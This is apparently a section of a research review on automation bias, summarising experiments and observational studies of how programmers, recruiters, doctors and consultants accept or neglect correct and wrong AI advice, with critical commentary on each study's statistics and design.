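AI reviewers also make mistaken statements about what code does. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how programmers respond to such statements. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result has the properties it should have. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The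 programmers could assume that the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly. About half of the assertions were wrong.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion and was just as high when they were mistaken. In the most extreme case, the function listed the values that two lists had in common, and the assertion failed if one of those values appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong. Programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 when they accepted one.

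Some assertions came with a plain-language explanation, but even accurate explanations did not significantly improve the programmers' judgement. Programmers did worst with explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when they had no explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy was significantly lower than with accurate explanations, and they were significantly more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). The summaries that AI tools attach to pull requests can also be true but omit the condition that matters.

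Kaufman and colleagues give two possible reasons why people accepted so many wrong assertions. They may have been inclined to believe the AI, or it may be harder to show that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. To reject the assertion about the two lists, for example, a programmer has to think of a list with a repeated value. The experiment cannot separate these reasons because it had no group that saw the same assertions attributed to a human. It shows that people often fail to catch wrong assertions, but not that automation bias is the cause.

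False approvals, in which an AI reviewer passes faulty code without comment, have received even less attention. One occurred by accident in Tufano's experiment, when ChatGPT raised no issues in the Python stopwatch program, which had four planted defects. The researchers do not report separate results for the developers who received that review. A proper test would show reviewers the same faulty change with an AI approval, a human approval or no approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists controlled studies of automation bias among reviewers of AI-written pull requests as future work.

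### Code with an AI label

Reviewers might check code less carefully if they know that AI wrote it, as they might if they know that a trusted colleague did. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers took human-written code from two open-source projects, all dating from before October 2021, and added faults to it. In two of the four files, one or two passages were labelled as written by a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

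Eye tracking showed that participants looked longer at labelled passages, and the difference grew with the complexity of the code. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage and about five seconds (33%) on a six-line passage. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages.

Khojah and colleagues also measured how far the eye jumps between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading. The label did not change the length of the jumps, and the researchers conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

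This may understate the effect of the label. Someone who reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but has had another chance to notice a fault. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. They could have settled the matter by counting the faults each participant reported, but they did not assess detection and told participants so in advance.

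Besides naming the author, the label also highlighted the passage and gave, in a comment above it, the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between prompt and code to see whether they matched, which takes time regardless of who wrote the code. The extra time may therefore come partly from the highlighting and the prompt rather than from the belief that AI was the author. The eye-tracking analysis covers only the marked passages, so it is unclear whether participants spent less time on the surrounding code as a result.

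In interviews, 20 participants reported using the same criteria for all code. One engineer decided that "it's all code" and needed equally careful review. The other 12 looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors from it and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A label could therefore create a blind spot even if it increases total review time, because a trusting reviewer may spend the extra time on style.

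An older experiment, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), found a similar shift in attention. Ten students reviewed six bug fixes, some of which had come from an automatic repair tool. The researchers randomly attributed three of the six to the tool and three to an invented human. Students looked more at the code itself when the label named the human, and more at the tests when it named the tool. Accuracy, time and acceptance rates did not differ significantly, but ten people are too few to rule out even large differences. The overall shift in attention is also less certain than it appears, because the paper's test statistic for it would not normally count as significant.

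If reviewers do turn to the tests when they believe a machine wrote the code, how well that works depends on who wrote the tests. In Bertram's experiment the project's developers had written them, but tests written by a coding agent can repeat the agent's own mistakes.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on whether telling people that an AI wrote the code helps them find errors. The researchers asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair three Java programs containing code by GitHub Copilot. They had chosen Copilot output for its errors, and the programs had 12 bugs in all. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the others nothing about its origin. The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs and the uninformed group 45%, a difference of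 about 1.6 bugs per person that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042).

The informed group also looked at the material for longer and reported more effort. Of the 14 people in the other group, 11 had not realised that AI had written the code, so reviewers may not adjust their checking without a label. But everyone in the experiment knew they had to validate and repair the code. In ordinary review most changes are sound, and a warning may have less effect once people have seen it on hundreds of harmless changes.

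Familiarity with AI may explain why a much larger experiment found no effect. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The description of each change included a sentence stating whether the author had used AI. This sentence made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. Nearly all the engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study at a large Chinese technology company, where only reviewers who had not adopted AI rated engineers who used it as less competent.

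Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues report ratings and numbers of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found. They also did not check whether each engineer had noticed the AI label. In optional written feedback, 28 of 238 responses about code with the label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for the other code, so at least some engineers had read it.

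A label can also make people reject AI work without good reason. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. AI had written both fixes, but the researchers then told participants that a human had written one and AI the other, and let them choose again. There were signs that people switched towards the supposedly human fix, and some said the label was their reason, though most ignored it. Switching because of the label is closer to under-reliance on AI than to automation bias, since these participants let false information replace their own judgement of the code.

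These experiments gave no sign that an AI label by itself makes reviewers less vigilant. People looked longer at code with the label, fixed more bugs in it or treated it the same as other code. Only two of the studies measured how well people judged the code, and both were small and relied mainly on students. None of the experiments showed reviewers the label together with a confidently worded AI summary and an AI approval, so the finding does not extend to that situation.

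Butler and colleagues also varied whether the code was labeled as written by a junior or a very senior engineer, and this label had a clearer effect. Reviewers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was labeled as a senior engineer's work. However, they did not leave significantly fewer comments on it, so the label may have changed their opinion of the code more than how closely they read it.

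## Experiments with AI advice in hiring, medicine and consulting

The effect of wrong advice is easiest to measure when people make the same decision with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none. Most coding experiments lack at least one of these conditions, but studies of recruiters, doctors and consultants come closer to including all three. Several also point to the opposite problem, under-reliance, in which people who work with a good AI often reject correct advice.

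### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less hard when their AI is more accurate. In the experiment, 181 freelance recruiters each decided which of 44 applicants for a software engineering job to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

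One group had no AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and their instructions described how good the AI was. Everyone judged four applicants alone for practice and eight more under their assigned condition, with feedback each time. The results cover the remaining 32 applicants and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. They add each group's estimated difference to the average of the group without AI:

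| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per applicant | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks to open parts of the résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua's main finding is that recruiters did better with an AI that was 75% accurate than with one that was 85% accurate. On the yes-or-no decisions, the gap was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.5). On the measure that also took confidence into account, the gap was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

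The evidence on time is stronger, but it fits the paper's title, which refers to falling asleep, less well. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer on each applicant than those without AI, a clear difference, but the extra time improved their accuracy very little. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those without AI, so by this measure the better AI did not make them less attentive. The number of clicks hardly differed between the groups.

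In the blog commentary *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) drew a different lesson from the same results. The more accurate AI would have made 85% of the decisions correctly by itself, but the recruiters' changes lowered that to about 74%. With the 75% accurate AI, their changes made no net difference. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

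Suppose the AI is right in a share A of cases, and a person follows a share r of its right recommendations and a share w of its wrong ones. For yes-or-no decisions,

accuracy = A × r + (1 − A) × (1 − w).

The person improves on the AI only if the errors they catch, (1 − A) × (1 − w), outnumber the right recommendations they overturn, A × (1 − r). Someone who catches half the errors of an 85% accurate AI gains 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, but loses the whole gain by rejecting about 9% of the AI's right recommendations. If the AI is 98% accurate and the person still catches half its errors, rejecting about 1% of its right recommendations cancels the gain.

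Recruiters with the 85% AI were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, so they must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. Recruiters with the perfect AI rejected about 15% of its advice. The main loss compared with the AI alone therefore came from under-reliance, although the paper is best known as a warning about over-reliance.

Over-reliance may have occurred as well, but Dell'Acqua does not report accuracy separately for the applicants that each AI got wrong. Recruiters followed 74% of the 85% AI's recommendations and 53% of the 75% AI's. Taken at face value, these figures imply that recruiters accepted about 48% of the better AI's wrong recommendations and only about 5% of the poorer AI's. It is hard to believe that people who are right 72% of the time by themselves could spot 95% of an AI's errors, so the share followed may not measure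 quite what it appears to.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the poorer one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". This wording could have changed how people worked. The practice round can't have taught them much about the difference, since the two AIs would make an average of 1.2 and 2 errors over eight applicants. Collins is more confident about the effect on time. If the wording caused that effect, a firm could get the extra attention by describing a good AI more cautiously instead of buying a worse one.

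### Racially biased recommendations

Errors in hiring can also form a pattern that isn't visible in any single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Most participants had little or no hiring experience. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had equally good résumés. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded trials in which someone chose that candidate. Participants had four minutes to read everything. They had no AI advice in the first of four trials. In the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations that they believed came from a real AI system.

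Because a participant had to pick three people, one racial group always got two places and the other got one. For high-status jobs, white candidates got the two places this often:

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | no AI | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
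| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The moderate bias in favour of white candidates came from tests of three real language models, so the 75% figure is the most relevant to employers. Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. The results for low-status jobs were similar.

The 90% figure is how often a white candidate gets the extra place, not a candidate's chance of an interview. When both groups are equally likely to get the extra place, every qualified candidate has a 75% chance of an interview. If white candidates get it 90% of the time, each white candidate's chance rises to 95%, while the chance for each of the other qualified candidates falls to 55%, which is still a large loss.

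People without AI favored neither group of candidates for high-status jobs, so the recommendations changed the choices of those who saw them. It is less clear that each participant made a mistake, because the candidates were equally good and a person who can't separate two résumés may reasonably let the AI decide. The harm is visible only across many decisions, and each participant made four. Reading the résumés carefully would not have revealed the bias, although under severe bias a participant could have noticed that the AI had recommended both members of one group and neither of the other.

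Distrust of the AI's recommendations gave participants limited protection. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the chance of choosing a majority of white candidates by about 45 percentage points. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and participants gave their ratings after making their choices. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. They report a 13% shift towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

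### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Medical experiments usually have a correct answer for each case, and some have found very large effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists thought came from an AI system. They rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

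| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which can lead to unnecessary follow-up tests.

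*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits the study with strong internal validity because it compares each reader with themselves. But the experiment had no readings without suggestions, and the 12 images may have been harder than the rest. Difficulty alone cannot explain a gap of 60 points, but the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

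Even here people did not always copy the AI. All three groups were wrong on about a fifth of the images for which it had suggested the correct answer. If the first column applies to the 28 correct suggestions in the main set of 40 images, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of that set and the very experienced ones on about 71%, compared with the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

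The review also cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. Readers may grow suspicious after seeing several odd suggestions, so a system that errs less often might mislead them with a larger share of its errors, while doing much less harm in total.

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the ChatGPT recommendations for three of the cases.

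Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18 points. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups performed equally well on those cases, the differences on the other three were about 28 and 37 points.

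Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger than the overall effect. The trial doesn't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have without ChatGPT, because every group had access to it. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

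A study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in the study's simulated diagnostic task, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, in which case someone who would be right 60% of the time would be right 94% of the time with correct advice.

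### When people neglect good advice

Doctors do not always get that benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which doctors worked on written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. The doctors with GPT-4 had better answers available but did not make enough use of them.

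This result is common. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together, and found that the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. A combination can fall short of that standard and still do better than a person without AI, as it did with the recruiters.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, examined why people make poor use of good advice. They paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false, with help from a system based on GPT-4o. The system gave the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had calibrated it so that about 90% of the statements it rated at 90% were true. Someone who always chose the answer the AI rated more likely would be right about 90% of the time on those statements. When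 the AI was confident, participants did significantly worse than they would have by always choosing that answer.

People could fall short in this way because they trust the AI too little or because they trust themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues compared participants' probability estimates with and without the AI's figure, and found that almost all of the shortfall came from overconfidence. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's information but far too much to their own impressions. Earlier research, also led by Nikhil Agarwal, found that radiologists underused AI predictions too, but attributed this to too little confidence in the AI. The two explanations call for different remedies, because publishing the AI's track record should help people who underrate it but may do little to reduce overconfidence.

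Participants in the fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts. If that loss of effort outweighs the value of the information, an employer could get better results by blurring the AI's predictions. Suppose people are right 72% of the time when the AI gives a probability of 60%, and 86% of the time when it gives 90%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, people are right 79% of the time overall. An employer could instead report 75% for every case, which is also accurate on average. Blurring helps only if people are then right more than 79% of the time.

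Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accuracy varies with the probability shown and found that blurring never helps in their task. Effort did drop, but too little to matter. In a second experiment, they tested five ways of dividing the work and predicted the accuracy of each to within 1.6 percentage points. This is better evidence than Dell'Acqua's one-point difference, though their task, fact-checking trivia online, may demand less sustained effort than a day of reading résumés.

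The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those cases barely improved accuracy, because a probability near 50% contains little information. People and the AI both contributed, but mostly by handling different cases. When a person had to make every decision, seeing the AI's prediction helped significantly, and showing one of three confidence levels worked about as well as showing an exact probability.

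Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of cases to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. But it would be barely more accurate than the AI alone, which means that a year or two of progress in AI removed nearly all the gain from human judgement on this task.

### Consultants on both sides of GPT-4's limits

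One consulting experiment found both a large benefit and a large loss from using the same model. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They use the term "jagged frontier" because an AI can be able to do one task but not another that looks equally hard to a person. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. The experiment used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, almost three years before the paper appeared.

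About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps from brainstorming to a press release. The others advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had adjusted the brand task in trial runs until GPT-4 gave the wrong answer to a straightforward prompt. The task's spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the conclusion.

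| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, AI raised quality, speed and output. Consultants who had done worse on an initial task gained most, but the stronger half also improved considerably. AI's advantage was about 30% in the overall quality scores, but 12% to 14% when design students with footwear experience rated the creativity of the shoe ideas.

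The brand task is among the clearest demonstrations of automation bias in professional work. Consultants without AI mostly answered the same question correctly, and everyone had the files containing the evidence against the AI's answer. The two AI groups together were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer, a difference reported as 19% in the abstract. The consultants had an incentive to do well, since the best performers were mentioned to their supervisors and the worst lost a form of recognition that affects bonuses. Most consultants with GPT-4 still reached the right recommendation.

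The guide to prompting may have made matters worse. The gap between 71% and 60% falls just short of statistical significance, but the people who received the guide also finished significantly faster. Learning to get more out of a tool does not teach people when to doubt it, and may encourage them to use it where they should not.

The graders who scored coherence did not know the correct answer. They gave higher marks to consultants who had used AI, including those whose recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the reports by their writing would have been more impressed by some of the mistaken ones.

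A single task, chosen because one model would get it wrong, cannot show how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary work, or whether it does more harm than good overall. A current model might well interpret the interviews correctly. The result should still apply to tasks that newer models get wrong, if people find those tasks just as hard to recognise.

### Why some studies find too much trust and others too little

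Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. A doctor might accept 80% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones. A researcher who plants errors will see the doctor accept half of them and report over-reliance. Another researcher gives the same doctor an AI that is right 90% of the time. By the formula above, the doctor is then right in 77% of cases, 13 points below the AI, and this researcher reports neglect. Both researchers are correct, because the doctor has trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Becoming more trusting or more sceptical of all suggestions would trade one kind of error for the other.

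Expertise can help people tell wrong suggestions from right ones, as it seems to have done for the very experienced radiologists, who caught more wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones. It can also just make people more independent. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters gained more than inexperienced ones from the AI with 75% accuracy, but less from the perfect AI, with which they made about 84% of decisions correctly, compared with 87% for inexperienced recruiters. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but the pattern is consistent with experienced recruiters overruling any AI more often. Doing so is useful when experts have relevant knowledge that the AI lacks. These recruiters may not have had such knowledge, since inferring mathematical ability from a résumé is an unusual task.

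*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. In the brand task, checking meant reconciling a spreadsheet with pages of interviews. In the fact-checking task, people formed their own impression of a statement almost at once and could prefer it without any effort. Such quick impressions could explain why people neglect advice on questions that look easy and defer to it on laborious ones, though no experiment here varied the effort of checking while keeping the rest of the task the same.

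Incentives explain less of the difference. The recruiters, consultants and fact-checkers all stood to gain from being right, yet the consultants relied too much on AI and the fact-checkers too little. Both errors were therefore common even with a moderate reward for accuracy. Incentives may still reduce them, since none of these experiments compared people with and without a reward.

The form of the advice probably also matters. A radiologist who sees only a category can't tell how certain the classification is, while the fact-checkers saw a probability they could weigh. A language model can add a fluent argument for its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The coherence scores in the consulting experiment suggest that the concern is reasonable. Explanations are not a reliable remedy,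 since they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### What carries over to software

Recruiters rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, but a developer who disagrees with an assistant about what a function does with an empty list can run it and find out in seconds. Where such a test exists, over-reliance on AI advice and neglect of it should both be smaller than in hiring or diagnosis, because the result settles the disagreement. Developers who run many such tests also learn where their assistant tends to fail, whereas three trials with a hiring tool are too few to show a recruiter this.

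Tests check only what someone thought to check. The consultants' brand task resembles a common situation in software, where the code and data look complete but an old discussion or a note in another file changes what the program should do. The subscription function that ignored time zones failed this way even though it passed its tests. The consulting result is therefore most relevant to errors about requirements, security and long-term design.

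Code reviewers also resemble the graders who did not know the right answer, because they often read a well-written description of a change before they have worked out what the change should do. If AI improves the description whether or not the code is correct, the quality of the writing becomes a poor guide to which changes need close review.

Programmers probably neglect correct advice too. If the Python programmers who accepted 74% of the correct AI-written assertions and 51% of the wrong ones behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 71% of its assertions correctly, well below the tool's own accuracy. They would presumably trust the tool more as they got used to it, but they would then also accept more of its remaining errors.

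The hiring results on race apply to code only by analogy. An AI reviewer might consistently prefer one of several equally good libraries or styles, and developers might follow it without any single choice being a mistake. A team would notice the pattern only by looking at many changes together.

The effect sizes should not be applied to coding, because they depend on how often the AI was wrong, which researchers set at 30% of the later mammograms and half of the doctors' cases. The arrangement that worked best for fact-checking also needs adjustment before a team lets an AI approve the code changes it is confident about. Agarwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer equally, but a faulty change that reaches customers can do far more harm than an unnecessary review. The team would also need confidence scores as well calibrated for its own code as the study's were for true and false statements.

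## Observation of developers at work and in repositories

Experiments mostly use short tasks that someone else has chosen. Observational studies follow developers through their own work, for an hour or for years, and can detect habits that take time to form. But nobody assigns AI at random in ordinary work, and researchers seldom know which of the AI's answers were wrong.

### Fourteen developers and their tools

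In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each. The developers could use any AI tool, and most chose ChatGPT. They thought aloud as they worked and afterwards answered questions about their decisions. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, which were distinct steps towards a single goal, such as editing a line, running the program or writing a prompt. Of these, 808 involved a language model.

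To classify the actions, the researchers and a cognitive psychologist started from a list of 239 biases, kept 90 that could affect work with an AI, and grouped them into 15 categories. Two researchers then labelled each action with every category that seemed to apply and settled disagreements by discussion. They found examples of 13 of the 15 categories.

They also marked reversed actions, which are those the developer later had to undo, redo or discard. Reversals are a sign of wasted effort, but an imperfect one. A sensible experiment that fails counts as a reversal, while a mistake that nobody notices within the hour does not. These were the most common categories among the AI-related actions:

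| Category | What the developer does | Actions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Takes a quick solution despite likely trouble later | 156 | 29% |
| Suggester preference | Prefers an automated suggestion without evidence that it is better | 102 | 22% |
| Familiarity preference | Keeps to familiar tools and methods | 89 | 28% |
| Memory bias | Uses whatever comes to mind most easily | 80 | 33% |
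| Belief confirmation | Chooses or reads answers to fit an earlier belief | 77 | 34% |
| Fixation | Holds on to a first assumption despite new evidence | 76 | 43% |
| Optimism or pessimism | Expects too much or too little of the tool or of themselves | 41 | 37% |
| Self-preference | Overvalues their own code or judgement | 31 | 39% |

In a typical case of instant gratification, a participant pasted in ChatGPT's code for styling a web page without being sure it would work. The code overwrote the existing styles and broke the page, and the participant went back to ChatGPT to restore them. Fixation could be just as harmful. One participant got an error from ChatGPT's code for reading a file because the file path was wrong, but blamed the programming environment and kept duplicating the same code.

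The category "suggester preference" includes automation bias. One participant, who did not want to deal with HTML, asked ChatGPT for a dashboard written entirely in Python and pasted in the answer without reading it. When it failed, the participant did the same with a second AI tool until, seven minutes later, a version ran without errors. Developers reversed 22% of the actions in this category, compared with 29% of all AI-related actions. Most of the suggestions may have been good enough, or developers may have missed their faults. It is unclear which from the recordings, because nobody checked whether the code was correct.

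Belief confirmation led to both over-reliance and under-reliance. One participant accepted ChatGPT's choice of charting library because they already had it in mind. Another received a faulty answer while debugging and then dismissed a correct one, assuming it was also wrong.

### How much bias did AI add?

Zhou and colleagues labeled 56.4% of AI-related actions as biased (456 of 808), compared with 43.7% of other actions (527 of 1,205). In the abstract, they describe 56.4% as the share of all biased actions that involved a language model, but by their counts that share is 46.4% (456 of 983), so most of the biased actions did not involve AI.

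*A Tale from the Trenches* (Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives a rough baseline. The team watched ten developers at a startup before assistants based on language models were in common use, and labelled 45.7% of 2,084 actions as biased, using ten categories. Zhou and colleagues applied the same categories to their own recordings and got 47.1%.

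This only weakly supports the idea that AI amplifies bias, since the overall share barely differed. Developers may now be using AI for the steps they would have gotten wrong anyway. The two studies also involved different people, workplaces and coders, and any of these differences could hide a real rise or fall.

The studies differ much more in how often developers reversed their actions. In the earlier study, developers reversed 80% of their biased actions and 31% of the rest. Under the same categories, developers in the newer study reversed 27% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues took this small difference as a sign that the old categories missed biases specific to AI, which was one reason they made the new list. But under the new categories, developers reversed 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions and 29.0% of the other AI-related ones. In the newer study, then, whether the researchers considered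 an action biased barely predicted whether the developer later reversed it.

The labelling may be part of the problem. The raters knew which actions involved AI and could see how each episode ended, and a decision looks more biased once it has gone wrong. Neither study reports how often raters independently agreed on the bias labels. Some labels also cover harmless behaviour, such as thanking a chatbot, which counts as humanization. Pasting in code to see whether it runs can look like instant gratification even when it is the quickest check available.

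The developers also chose when to use AI. Some gave it their most demanding work, such as debugging, and others gave it the tedious parts. If people turn to AI when they are stuck, AI-related actions will include more of the difficult moments, when people make more mistakes with or without AI. The two participants with the heaviest tasks had the most biased interactions with AI, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

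The statistical tests treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from 14 people and one wrong idea can lead to a long series of mistakes. In the earlier study, one developer reversed 91 actions because of a mistaken theory about a query. If the newer study's actions came in runs of eight with the same labels, the test statistic for the link between AI and bias would fall from 30.7 to about 3.8, at the usual threshold for significance. The study is therefore more useful for showing how developers go wrong with AI than for estimating how often they do.

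### Before and after agents arrive

Records of past work cover many more people. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after coding agents began to contribute. If automation complacency had set in, they should have put less effort into coding, testing or review.

A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up everything else that changed in the meantime. Awan therefore added 228 developers from repositories without agent activity and used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose reviewers left five comments per change before agents arrived and three afterwards, while reviewers in the control repositories went from six to four. The estimated effect of the agents is

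(3 − 5) − (4 − 6) = 0.

The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the agents.

Review became faster, less detailed and more permissive in repositories that adopted agents, but also in the control repositories. Awan concludes that broader changes in software development explain the decline in review better than agents do. Coding effort stayed stable, and testing improved modestly on all three measures. The only large effect was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer.

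The control developers may have been using AI too. Awan's data on agents come from *AIDev* (2026), a public collection of pull requests that coding agents authored. It does not include pull requests that developers submit under their own names after accepting autocomplete suggestions or pasting in code from a chatbot. If AI reduces review by two comments per change wherever people use it fully, and the control developers already use it 80% as much as the others, difference-in-differences would show a drop of only 0.4 comments, which is easy to miss. Awan's result is therefore better evidence about adding visible agents than about AI in general.

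The same limitation applies to data from the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. From mid-2025, 82% of the company's pull requests received an automated review, whether or not their author used AI that month. Comparing developers who used AI with those who did not therefore cannot show the effect of automated review, because both groups received it.

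Still, a general decline could have causes other than AI. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that reviewers paid less attention to test code in two large projects, Pandas and Spark, after the projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests automatically without AI. Reviewers may have relaxed because a machine was checking the code.

The gains in documentation and testing also need careful interpretation. An agent or chatbot can write a long description in seconds, so a longer description may not mean that the developer thought more about it. More tests are not necessarily better tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged Java pull requests with and without agents and concluded that the effect on test quality remains an open question.

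Engineers report a shift from writing code to checking it. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 eligible people who answered the first survey, 95 also answered the second. Overall, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly towards verification. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

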